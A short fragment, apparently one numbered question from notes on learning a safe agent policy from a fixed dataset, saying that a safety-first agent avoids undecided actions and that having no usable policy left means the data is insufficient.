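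6. What will the agent do about undecided actions? If safety comes first, it should avoid them, and if that leaves no policy good enough to use, the dataset is too small for the task.
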